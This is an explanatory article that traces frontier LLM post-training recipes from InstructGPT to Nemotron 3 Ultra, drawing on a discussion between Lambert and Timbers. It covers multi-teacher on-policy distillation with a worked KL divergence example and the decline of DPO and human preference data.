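In June 2026, Lambert went through the history of these recipes with Finbarr Timbers, a former colleague at Ai2 who had previously worked at DeepMind, in Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*. The table draws on their summary, which the RLHF Book also carries. (Their summary puts PPO in every Llama 2 round, but Meta used it only after the fourth version.)

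| Date | Model | Main stages |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | InstructGPT | SFT, reward model, PPO |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | SFT, rounds of rejection sampling, PPO at the end |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Six rounds of rejection sampling, SFT and DPO |
| November 2024 | Tülu 3 | SFT, DPO, RLVR |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | SFT, reinforcement learning with GRPO |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Short SFT, reasoning RL, SFT on selected answers, final RL |
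| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Six specialists, SFT on their answers, one mixed RL run |
| January 2026 | MiMo-V2-Flash | SFT, about six specialists, merged by distillation |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek-V4 | More than ten specialists, merged by distillation |
| June 2026 | Nemotron 3 Ultra | SFT, more than ten specialists, merged in two rounds |

DeepSeek-R1 gave RLVR a larger role than it had in Tülu 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which had used it in a small way. DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone, directly on the base model, and used its answers to help start the main run. SFT had been the stage where a model learned to be an assistant, but in R1 it mainly prepared the model for reinforcement learning and cleaned up the results. Lambert called large-scale RLVR the "primary driver" of the recipe, and Timbers pointed out that its gains didn't seem to level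 off as developers added compute.

### Specialists merged into one model

Reinforcement learning at this scale created a new difficulty. According to Lambert and Timbers, a single run that mixes maths, coding and agent tasks eventually makes the model better at one by making it worse at another. Developers responded by training a separate specialist for each subject and then combining the specialists. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash was the first model to do this with what its developers called multi-teacher on-policy distillation:

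1. Train a teacher for each subject, usually with SFT followed by reinforcement learning.
2. Have the general model, the student, write its own answer to a prompt.
3. Send the answer to the teacher for that subject and compare the two models' probabilities at every token.
4. Update the student to reduce the KL divergence between its probabilities and the teacher's.

Suppose there are two possible next tokens. The student gives each a probability of 0.5, and the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence of the student from the teacher is

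$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} = 0.51$$

If the student moves to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence falls to 0.04. PPO uses the same kind of quantity to keep a model near its starting point, but here it pulls the student towards a better model. The student also gets feedback on every token, while a program that checks the final answer gives only a single score for the whole response.

The merge is imperfect. Lambert read out a passage from Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra report, in which the team found it couldn't simply merge teachers whose training had differed substantially. Nvidia suspected that a teacher gives unreliable feedback on answers written in an unfamiliar style. It had developed the teachers and the student in parallel, which is convenient for a large company but makes such mismatches more likely. Lambert and Timbers also looked at how much of each teacher's advantage the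 student gained. For example, if a student starts at 60, its teacher scores 80 and the merged model scores 75, the student has recovered 75% of the difference. Timbers said a significant gap usually remained.

Not everyone merges specialists this way. Microsoft combined three of them into MAI-Thinking-1 by running SFT on their answers, then finished with more reinforcement learning. The published recipes for two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, consist of SFT followed by reinforcement learning, without this kind of distillation. Timbers noted that these two reports give opposite advice on sampling temperature. One recommends starting high and going lower, and the other recommends starting low and going higher.

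Lambert warned that companies choose how to describe their work, so their recipes may be more alike than they look on paper. He also thought a recipe reflects the organisation behind it. Ai2 used three simple stages partly because it couldn't coordinate more, while specialist models let a large company give each team its own subject. Meta's staff had given a similar reason for Llama 3's simple loop, so the loop may be a better guide to how other large companies organised their work than to which algorithms they used.

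### What is left of the Llama recipes

The clearest continuity between Llama 3 and later recipes is the use of specialist models. Meta trained a code expert and a multilingual expert, the latter on a mix of 90% multilingual text. It used both to collect better annotations, and the code expert also supplied answers for rejection sampling. The general model then learned from the results through SFT, which is roughly how DeepSeek-V3.2 and MAI-Thinking-1 learned from their specialists. Distillation on the student's own answers also predates the 2026 recipes. Google used it for Gemma 2, though with a single larger teacher.

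R1's training still includes rejection sampling, with SFT on the selected answers between two stages of reinforcement learning. Developers still train in repeated rounds, rely on model-written answers and use large models to teach smaller ones. They still check code by running it, though they now often use the result as a reward.

According to Timbers, nearly all the leading recipes dropped DPO after R1, with Olmo 3 as the main exception. Lambert's explanation is that DPO is most useful for cleaning up a model that has learned from other models' answers, as Olmo 3 did from Qwen's and DeepSeek's. A company that generates most of its data with its own models has less to clean up. By that reasoning, DPO should have been less useful to Meta than to Ai2, yet Meta found it worked well in 2024. This may be because DPO was also Llama 3's only direct way of learning from bad answers.

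Human comparisons, the most expensive part of both Llama recipes, now seem to play a smaller role. Lambert guessed that companies still use some but that synthetic preferences matter more, and he said reward models were no longer the main target of reinforcement learning. Timbers was less sure that this was all progress. Nvidia had kept a traditional RLHF stage for Nemotron 3 Super and reported large gains from it, and Timbers suspected that other companies had dropped theirs partly because such stages had become unfashionable.
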